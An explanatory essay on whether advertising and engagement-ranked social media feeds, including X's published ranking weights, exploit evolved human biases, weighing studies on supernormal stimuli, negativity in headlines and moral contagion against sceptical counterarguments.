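# How advertising and engagement-ranked media use evolved biases: evidence, regulation and the comparison with machine learning

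## Evolved shortcuts, attention and how feeds are ranked

Advertising and social media both depend on getting and keeping people's attention. People notice some things, such as faces, sudden movements and quarrels, faster than others. Natural selection plausibly shaped many of these reactions, and critics of the media business argue that companies now profit by exploiting them. Exploitation here means using a bias to get behaviour that benefits the company and that the person would not endorse on reflection. Whether the critics are right depends partly on biology and partly on how the companies make money and how their software works.

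### Cues that misfire

An evolved shortcut is a quick, inherited response to a cue that usually accompanied something important in ancestral conditions. The animal responds to the cue because it often can't check for the important thing itself. Herring gulls are a standard example. In the mid-20th century, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen noticed that adult gulls fed their newly hatched chicks only after the chicks pecked at the adults' bills, which are yellow with a red spot near the tip (Sundstrom, *Why do gulls have red spot their bills*). In the nest, pecking at something long and yellow with a red spot brings food, because nothing else there looks like that. This simple rule works as long as the cue and the food occur together. If the surroundings change and something else has the cue, the chick pecks at that instead.

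Tinbergen deliberately made supernormal stimuli, artificial cues that draw a stronger response than the natural cues the response evolved for. The psychologist Etcoff (2017) summarises the results in *Supernormal Stimuli*. Gull chicks pecked more at big red knitting needles than at real adult beaks, presumably because the needles were redder and longer. The chicks preferred the needles, which goes beyond mistaking them for beaks. Plovers responded more to eggs with black spots on white than to their own drabber brown-on-brown eggs, and oystercatchers rolled huge eggs into their nests to incubate.

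Writers who apply the idea to people usually start from these bird experiments, but popular accounts tend to leave out a problem with the gull work. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) re-examined the experiment usually cited for the chicks' preference for a red patch and found that the original data did not show one. Tinbergen had run a further test with red and black spots presented equally, in which the chicks did prefer red. He used that test to derive a correction factor and applied it to the earlier counts, which reduced the chicks' apparent preference for other colours. He was open about this at first but had stopped mentioning it by his books of 1951 and 1953, according to a news report reposted in Blipfoto's *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, where ten Cate comments that "a lot of small steps make a big one." The problem concerns the colour of the patch, so it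 does not affect the findings about knitting needles and outsize eggs.

Two entomologists, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz, found a cleaner case by accident in Dongara, Western Australia, in September 1981. Male jewel beetles there fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females. Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* describes how the pair saw males land on discarded 375 ml beer bottles and try to mate with them. The two men then set out four bottles on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males in all mounted them. One male held on while ants bit into his genitals. None of the six left until the researchers pushed it off, according to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), which draws on the original paper.

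Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggested that the colour of the glass and the light reflecting off its small raised bumps triggered the males' sexual response, which is as far as their evidence goes. They offered the males bottles but no live females, so the test shows a strong response to the wrong object but not whether males prefer bottles to females. The ants' attack makes it fairly clear that the response did the male no good.

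The stubby carried the beetles' cue by accident, and their shortcut had evolved in a place without glass. Animals also exaggerate their own signals to attract or deceive one another, but this takes many generations. Etcoff points out that people can redesign a signal in real time, with cosmetics or a retouched photograph. An industry that depends on attention has a strong reason to try many designs.

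### How attention becomes revenue

Most large social media services are free for ordinary users and sell ad space to advertisers. They usually auction each ad slot separately, just before it loads. Advertisers tell the platform in advance whom they want to reach and what they will pay. The platform's software selects the advertisers whose target audience includes the current user, estimates how likely that user is to click on each ad, and compares how much money each ad would bring in.

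Suppose a shoe shop bids $2 per click and a games company bids $1, and the software estimates a 1 percent chance of a click on the shoe ad and a 3 percent chance on the game ad. Showing the shoe ad would earn 2 cents on average and showing the game ad would earn 3, so the game ad gets the slot despite the lower bid. Many real auctions also factor in ad quality, and many charge the winner less than it bid. Still, more minutes in the feed mean more slots to sell, and a higher chance of a click makes each slot worth more.

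So the platform has a reason to care about everything that surrounds the ads. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, explains that companies tune their feeds to increase outcomes such as session length, engagement and return visits per day because these represent attention they can sell. Engagement here means measured user behaviour: clicks, viewing time, likes, comments, shares and return visits. Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, wrote in a post, "Our algorithm tries to optimize time spent on X." He added that posts with links therefore get less attention, because people who click away spend less time on the site (Axios, *Musk says X discourages links in posts*, 2023).

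### Inside a ranked feed

A recommender system does this tuning by selecting and ordering content for each user, usually with models trained on past behaviour. Engagement ranking means ordering content by how much a model predicts that user will engage with it. X is the easiest example to study because it has published parts of its code since 2023. It is also fairly typical. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the 2023 version a standard engagement prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use.

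When somebody opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts, including recent ones from accounts the person follows and posts from strangers that look promising given the person's history. In the code that X released in August 2026, this pool holds a few thousand posts, according to the walkthrough *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. A model then makes about sixty predictions per post about how this person would respond. These include the chance of a like, a reply, a repost, a copied link, a new follow, a mute, a block or a report, and an estimate of how many seconds the person will spend looking at the post.

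To turn sixty numbers into one, the system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability that this user takes action i on this post, and wᵢ is the weight the company gives that action. For viewing time, p is a number of seconds. Unwelcome actions, such as reporting the post, have negative weights. The system sorts the posts by score and keeps the top fifty, more than the thirty-five it will show, because later checks for rule-breaking content will remove a few. The user's responses to those thirty-five become new training data for the models that make the next round of predictions.

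The formula uses the probability that the person now looking at a post will like it, not the number of likes the post already has. When the August code came out, some people misread the formula as a tally of votes and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. That figure came from dividing the weight on reports, 234, by the weight on likes, 0.5. Reports are rare, so their probability is tiny, and the weight has to be large for that probability to matter.

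An invented example shows how much a feed's ranking depends on the weights given to likes, replies and reposts. Post A is a friend's photograph of a new puppy, and Post B is a stranger's remark that dog owners are selfish. The reader would probably like the photograph and scroll on, but is more likely to reply to the remark. In this example, a like has a weight of 0.5, a repost has a weight of 1, and a reply is tested at two different weights.

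| | Post A (puppy) | Post B (remark) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 4% |
| Chance of a repost | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 4% |
| Score with reply weight 1 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Score with reply weight 13.5 | 0.255 | 0.57 |

The puppy leads by almost two to one with the low reply weight, but the remark leads by more than two to one with the high weight, even though the posts and the reader are the same. The order changes when the weight passes 3, the point at which 0.12 + 0.01w equals 0.03 + 0.04w. A penalty can reverse the order again. If the high-weight formula also subtracts 74 times the chance that the reader marks a post "not interested", and that chance is 0.1 percent for the puppy and 0.6 percent for the remark, the puppy leads by 0.181 to 0.126.

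### X's weights since 2023

Twitter published those figures for likes, reposts, replies and negative feedback in the spring of 2023, which Narayanan described as the first time a major platform had released its engagement formula. The weights changed almost at once. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported a first version in which a reply was worth 27 reposts. *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, from Landian News, listed revised weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The largest positive weight, 75, went to a reply that the post's author then engages with, according to Social Media Today, and staying in a post's conversation for two minutes or more had a weight of 10. PostEverywhere, a company that sells posting software, lists −74 for negative feedback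 and −369 for a report.

That list is now out of date. In January 2026 X released code for a rebuilt system that replaced hand-made features with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*. The model derives from Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. The August 2026 release was much larger and included the weights for the different signals, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The weight for a like was still 0.5, while a reply had fallen to 5 and copying a post's link counted for 20.

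The August code also adjusts the score after adding up the terms. Each further post by the same author counts for less, down to a quarter of its score, and posts from strangers lose 25 percent. The weight for replies rises from 5 to 20 on an original post if the reader and its author follow each other. In the example of the puppy and the remark, if the reader and the friend follow each other, the reply terms are now equal (0.01 × 20 and 0.04 × 5 are both 0.2), and the stranger's total is then reduced by 25 percent.

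X continues to adjust its ranking weights. Mick, a user who reads every release, found in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* in December 2026 that the weight for a like was 0.708 and that the penalty for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. Comparing raw weights across years means little because the models whose outputs they multiply have also changed. The repeated changes do show that X treats the weights as adjustable settings, which somebody has to choose.

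### What the numbers stand in for

The sixty predictions are proxies, or measurable quantities used in place of what is really wanted. None of them measures whether the person was glad to have seen the post. Viewing time is the clearest example of the problem. A person may look at a post for forty seconds because it is good, because it is badly written and hard to follow, or because it shows a car crash. In each case the forty seconds are worth much the same to a company that sells advertising slots, but not to the person. Musk's remark about links shows the same problem, because an excellent article on another site takes the reader away and so counts as a loss.

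Narayanan thought it a good sign that the 2023 formula apparently made no use of pauses while scrolling. He argued that optimising for such involuntary signals amplifies "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking", even when they would never share it. The formula's bonus for spending two minutes in a conversation is a little inconsistent with his praise. By August 2026 the formula also included viewing time, weighted at 0.004 per second. On the coefficients alone, it takes 125 seconds of viewing to match a certain like. Likes are seldom certain, however, and ten predicted seconds add as much as an 8 percent chance of one, though the way the model scales its predictions may change that ratio in practice.

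An evolved shortcut would produce just this kind of involuntary pause, and a company can exploit the shortcut without knowing that it exists. An advertiser can upload ten pictures for the same shoe, let the platform show each one to a few thousand people, and put the budget behind whichever collects the most clicks. The winner may have had a face looking into the camera or just a brighter background, but the advertiser can profit without finding out why it won. Platforms test changes to their feeds in much the same way, by giving two versions to different groups of users and comparing the figures.

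Inside the recommender the search is more thorough still, because the models learn directly from what people did. Narayanan notes that two models with different algorithms but the same training data will generally behave much more alike than two models with the same algorithm and different data, because the regularities come from the users. If people reliably stop for quarrels, a model that predicts their behaviour well will have learned this from the data, and someone reading the source code would not find it there. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute, makes the same observation about the version built on Grok, whose preferences are in the trained model and no longer in lines of code that anyone can inspect.

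Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in August 2026 that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor", ragebait being posts that provoke anger to get a reaction. People who replied angrily had been shown more of what angered them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) carried Bier's statement, in which he did not suggest that anyone had set out to promote anger. The company had rewarded replies, and provoking anger turned out to be a good way to get them. Bier said that putting extra weight on replies to friends had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data. He called the change a "15x boost", but the published code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large.

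By December, X had also written labels for posts that solicit replies, shares or clicks. If a post has the reply label, the replies it is likely to get are supposed to add nothing to its ranking score. Mick could not tell whether the rule was in force yet, because the final switch that controls it is missing from the public code.

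## The case that advertising and feeds exploit evolved biases

Critics of the media business from psychology, philosophy and biology think X's trouble with ragebait is to be expected when companies compete for the attention of people with inherited habits, though it could have been a one-off mistake in setting a weight. Some of these critics blame products, some advertisements and some feeds, but their reasoning is similar.

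### Sugar, mimicry and gossip

In *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), the psychologist Deirdre Barrett extends Tinbergen's idea from birds to modern consumers. *I Am a Fake Loop* (Hendlin, 2018) summarises her view that human senses and instincts suit the narrow range of foods, mates and threats that people's ancestors met, and that companies now sell exaggerated versions of these. A taste for sugar served primates well while sugar was rare and unrefined, but it makes people ill now that manufacturers add sugar to most packaged food. Barrett concludes that "listening to what your body wants" is a losing strategy in a world designed to stimulate hunger. But she thinks people can recognise an artificial stimulus and stop responding to it, unlike a bird that keeps sitting on a plaster egg.

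Yogi Hendlin, a philosopher at Erasmus University Rotterdam, treats advertising as a kind of mimicry. A hoverfly has the stripes of a wasp, so birds leave it alone. Hendlin argues that advertisers copy signals that other humans respond to by instinct, such as signs of status or friendship, and attach them to goods that don't supply what the signals promise. He cites a study of food commercials during children's television, in which fast-food chains mostly promoted fun and the social benefits of a children's meal.

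Advertising and feeds can exploit evolved biases without anyone planning it. Hoverflies came to look like wasps because birds ate fewer of the ones that did. Hendlin thinks that most advertisers likewise have little or no understanding of the instincts they use. Their trade selects for profit alone, and selecting for one trait tends to damage others, as with golden retrievers and their bad hips.

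Hendlin ran no experiments, and much of his evidence concerns products rather than advertising. Orange juice without the fibre and tobacco cured to be gentle on the throat are easy to overconsume because the fibre and the harshness used to make people stop. Advertisements don't remove these physical limits, so the case against advertising needs separate evidence.

The biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu make a similar argument about information in Scientific American's *Social Media Is Junk Food for Information Foragers*. Learning helped people's ancestors to survive and reproduce, so people evolved to enjoy it for its own sake, much as they enjoy sugar and fat. For most of history information was scarce, and people gathered it by exploring their surroundings and by watching and gossiping with a few hundred others at most. The internet now supplies an endless amount, and people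 spend much of their time online on fluff. Bergstrom and Ogbunu add that people looking for information now have opponents, because platforms funded by advertising use records of people's behaviour to compete for their attention. They think it would take "extraordinary optimism" to expect old habits to work well there.

In Scientific American's *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other*, the social psychologist William Brady groups the information that people most readily learn from under the acronym PRIME, for prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional. Each preference once had a use. Copying successful people is an efficient way to learn, and noticing those who break moral rules lets a community punish them and go on cooperating. Engagement ranking amplifies PRIME information because it holds attention, and the cues then become less reliable. People can fake prestige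 online, and a feed full of moral accusations produces more conflict than cooperation. In *Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks*, Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues (2023) use the term "functional misalignment" for the mismatch between social learning, which supports cooperation and problem-solving, and ranking that companies design to increase engagement.

### The argument in four steps

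An optimiser, here, is any person or system that tries many options and keeps whatever scores best on some measure. With that word the shared argument is short:

1. People inherit biases in what they notice, want and learn from.
2. These biases were useful on average in the conditions in which they evolved.
3. Advertisers, publishers and recommender systems are optimisers for sales, clicks or viewing time, so they will find whatever triggers the biases.
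4. The optimiser's gain is not the person's gain.

Therefore optimisers will tend to exploit people's biases.

"Useful on average" in the second step allows a bias to be wrong nearly all the time. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. Running away costs it C in lost energy and feeding time, and staying put when there is a predator costs it L. If the chance of a predator is p, the animal should run whenever

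p × L > C

If C is 1 and L is 1,000, the animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above one in 1,000. It will then run from the wind hundreds of times for each real predator and still do better than an animal that waits to be sure. But anyone who can produce the rustle at will can make the animal run repeatedly when there is no predator.

As with the ten pictures of a shoe, the optimiser needs no knowledge of psychology for the third step. Michel and Gandon point out in *Pay Attention* that only someone who studied a system's recommendations afterwards would recognise a bias in them.

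The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which is too weak as it stands. A restaurant's gain is not the diner's gain either, yet both can be satisfied. Exploitation requires that the business gains while people lose something by responding, or regret it. Critics have to show this case by case, even if they have good evidence for the first three steps.

### Threats and bad news

The best-supported bias is a tendency to react more strongly to bad things than to good ones. In 2019 the political scientists Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir published an experiment in which more than a thousand people in 17 countries watched television news stories while sensors on their fingers tracked their sweating and pulse. On average, people reacted more strongly to negative stories than to positive ones. Reactions varied a great deal between individuals, and the country they lived in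 explained little of that variation.

A negativity bias that holds on average across 17 countries is unlikely to have a purely local cause. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) also cites research in which the bias appears in infancy. We would expect both findings if natural selection produced the bias, but they don't quite prove that it did. Infants learn fast, and people in every country have reason to watch for bad events, so the bias could be learned.

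Robertson and colleagues tested whether the bias affects what people choose to read, using years of experiments that the website Upworthy had run on its own readers. Upworthy was founded in 2012 and pioneered clickbait. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site then showed the most promising ones to different readers and compared the click rates. Because the story was the same each time and the headlines were assigned at random, a consistent difference in clicks had to come from the wording.

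The researchers obtained 22,743 of these experiments, run between January 2013 and April 2015. After excluding the many that tested pictures and did not vary the headline, they had 12,448 experiments on 53,699 headlines, with about 2.8 million clicks from 205 million views. They counted positive and negative words with a standard word list. They had registered their predictions before receiving this part of the data, so they could not fit the hypothesis to the result.

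In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. These changes are relative to a low click rate. The average headline got 139 clicks per 10,000 views, and one more negative word would bring that to about 142.

One published example suggests that other differences between headlines can matter much more than the number of negative words. A story about a girl and some cartoons had four headlines, each with one negative word by the researchers' count. The headline with "crushed" had a click rate of 1.10 percent, two-thirds higher than the 0.66 percent for the one with "troubling". The 2.3 percent increase is small by comparison, though a publisher with hundreds of millions of views would still want it.

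Matias (2024), one of the researchers who published the archive, reported that 22 percent of its tests, run from June 2013 to January 2014, had probably not assigned readers at random. His best guess was that a server cache had shown everybody the same headline for a while before switching to the next. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. A second team, in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, compared 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same archive and also found that negative emotion words raised clicks.

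The results for separate emotions do not fit the evolutionary account well. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that fearful and angry words would raise clicks, because people who noticed danger and hostility would have been more likely to survive. Sad words did raise clicks, but fearful and moral words lowered them, and angry words had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more for what people share publicly than for what they read in private. That may be true, but a bias that evolved to help people notice danger should also affect private reading.

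The study also provides little evidence about whether readers were harmed. Upworthy marketed itself as a positive outlet, so readers who clicked on bad news had apparently come for good news, which hints at harm. But the archive has no data on individual readers, and Robertson and colleagues make no claim about how anyone felt. A person who clicked on a heartbreaking headline may have been glad to read the story.

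Negative wording does not always increase sharing, either. *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* reports that tweets about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, got more retweets the more negative they were, while positive wording made no difference. But in *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science*, tweets that mentioned research papers on the disease got 7.5 percent more retweets for each positive word, and negative words had no clear effect. A system that learns from engagement would pick up both patterns, but only the first looks like a bias towards threats.

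### Animals and faces

Advertisements are full of faces and animals, and people seem to notice both unusually fast. The psychologists Joshua New, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby tested this in 2007 by showing viewers pairs of photographs that flickered back and forth and were identical except for one item. Viewers spotted the change faster and more often when the item was an animal or a person than when it was a plant, tool, building or vehicle.

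The comparison with vehicles makes this better evidence of an evolved bias than most. City dwellers have good reason to watch for cars, which can kill them, and little reason to watch for antelope. If attention depended only on experience, people should have noticed changes to cars at least as quickly as changes to animals. However, the experiment measured only how quickly people noticed a change, and noticing the dog in an advertisement doesn't harm anyone.

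Etcoff links faces to supernormal stimuli. In her studies, people responded more positively to a woman's face when she wore make-up that only increased the contrast between her features and the surrounding skin. This resembles the knitting needle, where exaggerating one part of a natural cue also strengthened the response. She suspects that retouched pictures also make ordinary faces less appealing by comparison. That would harm people who look at many such pictures, but her essay includes no measurements of the effect.

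### Moral and emotional words

Moral words put readers off at Upworthy, but on Twitter they appeared to help messages spread if they were also emotional. For *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used one dictionary of moral words and another of emotional words, and classed words that appeared in both, such as "hate", as moral-emotional. They then estimated how the number of retweets varied with each kind of word, allowing for the size of the author's following and for pictures and links.

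Each moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with about 20 percent more retweets, so a tweet with two such words would be expected to get about 1.44 times as many (1.2 × 1.2) as a tweet with none. Purely moral words made little or no difference, and purely emotional words were associated with more retweets on two of the three topics.

A simple preference for bad news can't explain this. Negative moral-emotional words helped tweets about climate change spread. Most tweets about same-sex marriage were celebratory, and on that topic each positive moral-emotional word nearly doubled retweets, while each negative one reduced them. Sad words, which had raised clicks at Upworthy, were associated with fewer retweets on all three topics.

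In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) reproduced the original study's figures from its own data, then applied its method to six other collections of tweets, on subjects such as Brexit and the #MeToo movement. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of the six, and one of those two results disappeared when they added the original study's controls.

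Burton and colleagues then tested a deliberately absurd theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The number of these letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and in five it was a better predictor than the number of moral-emotional words alone. Longer tweets have more of every letter, so length may account for part of this. Something just as irrelevant could account for the moral-emotional result.

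In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025), Brady, Rathje and colleagues responded with a larger, preregistered replication and pooled all the data they could find from five laboratories.

| Test | Material | Change in sharing per moral-emotional word |
|---|---|---|
| Brady and colleagues, 2017 | Gun control | +19% |
| | Same-sex marriage | +17% |
| | Climate change | +24% |
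| Burton and colleagues, 2021 | Mueller investigation | +27% |
| | COVID-19 | +1%, compatible with zero |
| | Four other collections, without the full controls | No clear change, or a decrease |
| Brady and colleagues, 2025 | Replication, 849,266 messages | +15% |
| | 27 studies pooled | +12% (likely range 6% to 19%) |

The pooled 12 percent is the best single figure. It is a little over half the original estimate, and it averages over topics on which the effect ranges from strong to absent. Pooling also doesn't resolve the objection behind the XYZ test, because the evidence from all 27 collections of tweets is correlational.

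In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) improved on dictionaries by having a language model judge the moral content of tweets in the three original collections and Burton's six. Moral content predicted more retweets in seven of the nine. The work is still in progress, and it concerns moral content in general, which the 2017 study found made little difference without emotion. They also report effects several times larger than dictionaries give, but that comparison is unreliable because their dictionary figures match the 2017 results for purely moral words on the three original topics, and Burton's results for moral-emotional words on COVID-19 and the Mueller investigation.

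Experiments are a better answer to the XYZ objection. In *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*, Brady and Van Bavel (2025) ran five experiments with a total of 2,498 people and found that including moral-emotional expressions in a political message made people more inclined to share it. The experiments measured only intentions, which people may not act on, but they showed that the wording caused the increase in those intentions.

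The same experiments complicate the fourth step of the argument. Members of their own party saw people who shared such messages as more committed, while members of the other party saw them as less open-minded and less worth talking to. So sharers may get something they want, a better standing among their friends, while political conversation in general suffers. That is a kind of harm, but it doesn't fit the idea of a person tricked into acting against their own interests.

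It is harder to say whether this response evolved than it was for animals. At most, people inherit a readiness to attend to moral conflict and learn which words, such as "hate", go with it. *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion*, by Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel, attributes the spread of moralised posts to a combination of people's motives for sharing, what catches their attention, and the design of the platform. Inheritance could plausibly have shaped the first two, but the model would work just as well if people had learned them.

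### Prestige and group membership

People prefer to learn from those who seem successful, a tendency called prestige bias. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* describes research by Henrich and Broesch in Fijian villages, where people were more likely to learn from those they thought successful or knowledgeable, sometimes about subjects those people weren't known for. Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, found support for the theory in an online learning task, but noted that few researchers had tested its basic predictions. Because the bias appears in small villages, mass media probably didn't create it. But copying successful people is also sensible, and a person could work that out without an evolved bias.

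The villagers relied on how successful someone appeared to be, a tendency that advertisers can exploit. A footballer's fame is real, but it isn't evidence of which razors are good. On social media, people can judge status by follower and like counts, which are easier to inflate than a reputation for fishing in a village where everyone can see the catch.

Some of the evidence on group membership comes from the same tweets. Brady's team estimated users' politics from the accounts they followed, then compared retweets by people on the same side as the tweet's author with retweets by people on the other side. The boost from moral-emotional words was larger within the author's side by 20 percent for gun control and 34 percent for climate change, with no clear difference for same-sex marriage. These figures are hard to interpret because people tend to follow others like themselves (homophily) and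 mostly retweet what they see.

In Kellogg Insight, a magazine from Northwestern University's business school, Brady explains that a bias towards learning from one's own group used to help communities agree on norms. Online, users who regularly see extreme views with many likes may come to think those views are more common than they are. This is a more definite harm than any in the headline or retweet studies, because a person who misjudges what others think is mistaken even if they enjoyed the reading. Brady cites research in which people overestimated how far apart the political sides were after algorithms had amplified extreme views. He is more cautious about whether feeds make people themselves more polarised, and calls the question "hotly contested" because field experiments on Meta's feeds have produced conflicting results.

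Brady's team is working on ranking algorithms that would penalise PRIME information and still increase engagement. If they succeed, a company could stop amplifying these biases without losing revenue, and the conflict of interest in the fourth step would be smaller than the critics think.

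## The case that the claim of exploitation is overstated

Sceptics can deny that anyone is exploiting the audience while accepting that bad news gets more clicks and moral outrage more retweets. Some doubt that findings about gulls and beetles apply to people. Others think the critics pay too much attention to audiences and too little to the people who post. Economists tend to ask why people would keep coming back to something that made them worse off.

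### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Tinbergen and his colleague Konrad Lorenz explained behaviour such as the gull chick's pecking as a fixed sequence. A simple cue (the "sign stimulus") activated an "innate releasing mechanism", which set off a "fixed action pattern". A supernormal stimulus was a cue that activated this mechanism more effectively than the natural cue did. Researchers on animal behaviour have since dropped most of this scheme, but writers who apply the idea of supernormal stimuli to people still mostly rely on it. Without the releasing mechanism, the term "supernormal stimulus" describes a strong response but doesn't explain why it occurs.

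Even junk food, the usual human example, may be a poor one. Tinbergen's chicks preferred the needles to real beaks, but people may overeat sugary and fatty food because the mechanisms controlling appetite fail to make them stop. Hendlin's examples of juice without fibre and tobacco without harshness fit this explanation better than his own, because in both cases the manufacturer removed something that limits consumption. The cause would also matter for feeds. Toning down exaggerated posts should help if the exaggeration holds people's attention, but if people stay because nothing prompts them to leave, a stopping point would help more, whatever the posts contain.

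People also differ from gulls in making their own supernormal stimuli, which affects how far anyone can exploit them. In a piece for Rorotoko, Barrett notes that animals mostly encounter such stimuli when an experimenter builds them. She finds the human habit alarming, but it gives people some control that gulls lack, because a manufacturer has to drop a product that people stop buying.

People also learn many of their responses. Lorenz himself pointed out that a flag's colours work on learned perceptions, and the same is true of a brand's logo. A learned response may be absent in another country, and people can replace it with a different one.

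People can also warn each other. Parents, teachers and journalists pass on what they know about sales tricks, and governments make rules, so a defence can spread within a few years. A gull chick fooled by a needle can't warn the next brood, so gulls would have to evolve a defence through natural selection.

Finally, the person who makes the stimulus and the person who responds to it may both gain. In *Cultural evolution from the producers' standpoint*, André, Baumard and Boyer (2023) discuss the idea that music and stories are "cheesecake for the mind", as the psychologist Steven Pinker put it. They agree that storytellers, like pastry chefs, have to know what people like. But they think much of culture is closer to healthy food, because it benefits the audience as well as the producer. For instance, a traditional healer gains a reputation, and the patient may feel better through a placebo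 effect, though this isn't the benefit the healer promised. They call it manipulation when the producer gains and the consumer loses, and give religious cults and recreational drugs as examples. Only evidence about the particular case can show whether it involves manipulation or mutual benefit.

André and colleagues measure gains in biological fitness, roughly the number of surviving descendants. Most people want other things from television, and a film can be worth watching even if it does not increase the viewer's fitness. André and colleagues' categories therefore help explain why a practice persists, but they are a poor guide to whether viewers would endorse it.

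### Explanations made up afterwards

The claim that these biases evolved is also hard to test, because nobody can observe the human mind evolving and a clever writer can find an ancestral use for almost any habit. *The Evolution of the Human Mind* dismisses whole books on the evolution of human cognition as "a mixture of pure speculation and inventive stories".

The Upworthy study shows how easily even careful researchers who register their predictions in advance can revise a theory to fit the result. After finding that fearful words lowered clicks, Robertson and colleagues suggested that fear might matter more for sharing. If a theory can be revised to fit either more clicks or fewer, it explains neither result until someone tests the revised version.

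The best reply is that some evolutionary hypotheses make predictions that could prove false. New, Cosmides and Tooby (2007) reasoned that hunter-gatherers most needed to keep checking on people and animals, since a person might be a friend, a mate or an enemy, and an animal might be food or a predator. Their "animate monitoring hypothesis" would have failed if people viewing their flickering photographs had noticed changes to vehicles as quickly as changes to animals. A summary from the University of California, Santa Barbara, compares the bias to the appendix, which people still have because it was useful to their ancestors.

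Few of the biases that critics say feeds exploit have passed a test like that. However, the argument for exploitation does not depend on a bias having evolved, because trial and error will find a learned weakness as easily as an inherited one. Critics who drop the claim that a bias evolved lose their main reason for thinking it is universal and hard to overcome, but the conflict of interest between company and user remains.

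People's ability to warn each other also offers limited protection, because a warning takes months or years to spread, while a platform can try a new design on thousands of users in an afternoon. Culture gives people better defences than a gull has, but it also improves advertisers' methods.

### Why people post

The headline and retweet studies tried to explain what spreads by what appeals to readers. Acerbi (2026), who studies cultural evolution at the University of Trento, argues in *The cultural ecology of social media* that this leaves out half of the explanation, which is what people gain by posting and sharing and how each platform affects those gains. People post to build a reputation, to show which group they belong to, or to join in with what others are doing, and information often spreads as a by-product.

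Stories about danger may spread because readers can't ignore them, but sharing them also makes a person look alert and competent. Research on the BBC's website suggests that what people share is a poor guide to what interests them. Readers most often opened stories about accidents and disasters but most often shared stories about social welfare, science and technology. Across categories, reading and sharing were slightly negatively correlated.

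Acerbi applies the same reasoning to moralised posts, which Brady's team had explained mostly by how people react to them. People who condemn the other party in a post show their own side where they stand, so writing it can be sensible even if it persuades nobody. This fits experiments by Brady and Van Bavel, in which people saw members of their own party who shared such messages as more committed.

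Unequal attention is not necessarily evidence of audience bias. Papers by women get less attention on social media than papers by men, but women are also substantially less likely to promote their own papers, even after allowing for academic status and productivity. The gap in attention could therefore arise without any bias among readers.

People also alter what they pass on. In 2009, Facebook had no share button, so users repeated messages by copying and pasting them. Researchers found more than 470,000 exact copies of one status update, which said that nobody should die because they could not afford health care. But across the popular messages they studied, about 11% of copies differed from the original. Some people rewrote the health care message to complain about taxes or demand beer.

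The kind of content that succeeds also depends on the setting. Archaeologists on X do better with good news and professional achievements than with confrontation, though political users on X reward attacks on opponents. New York Times readers were more likely to email exciting, positive stories to people they knew. These differences would be hard to explain if inherited biases alone determined what succeeds.

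Acerbi adds that the content of a post only weakly predicts how well it will do. Models that predict engagement from content typically explain about 10 to 20 percent of the variation between posts (an R² of 0.1 to 0.2), and some do considerably worse. He attributes the weak prediction to the variety of goals and communities. Luck could explain much of it just as well, since an early like or a famous follower can make a dull post successful.

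Critics have a good answer to the low R². A weak predictor is powerful when it chooses from a large pool. With an R² of 0.15, the correlation between predicted and actual engagement is √0.15, or about 0.39. Suppose a platform ranks several thousand posts with this predictor and shows only the top 1 percent. If the scores follow a bell curve, those posts average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in predicted engagement. Their actual engagement then averages

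0.39 × 2.7 ≈ 1

standard deviation above the mean, which is more than about five-sixths of the posts in the pool get. Real engagement is more lopsided than a bell curve, so the figure is rough. But X's feed also picks a few dozen posts out of a few thousand, and its models know far more about each user than a word count does.

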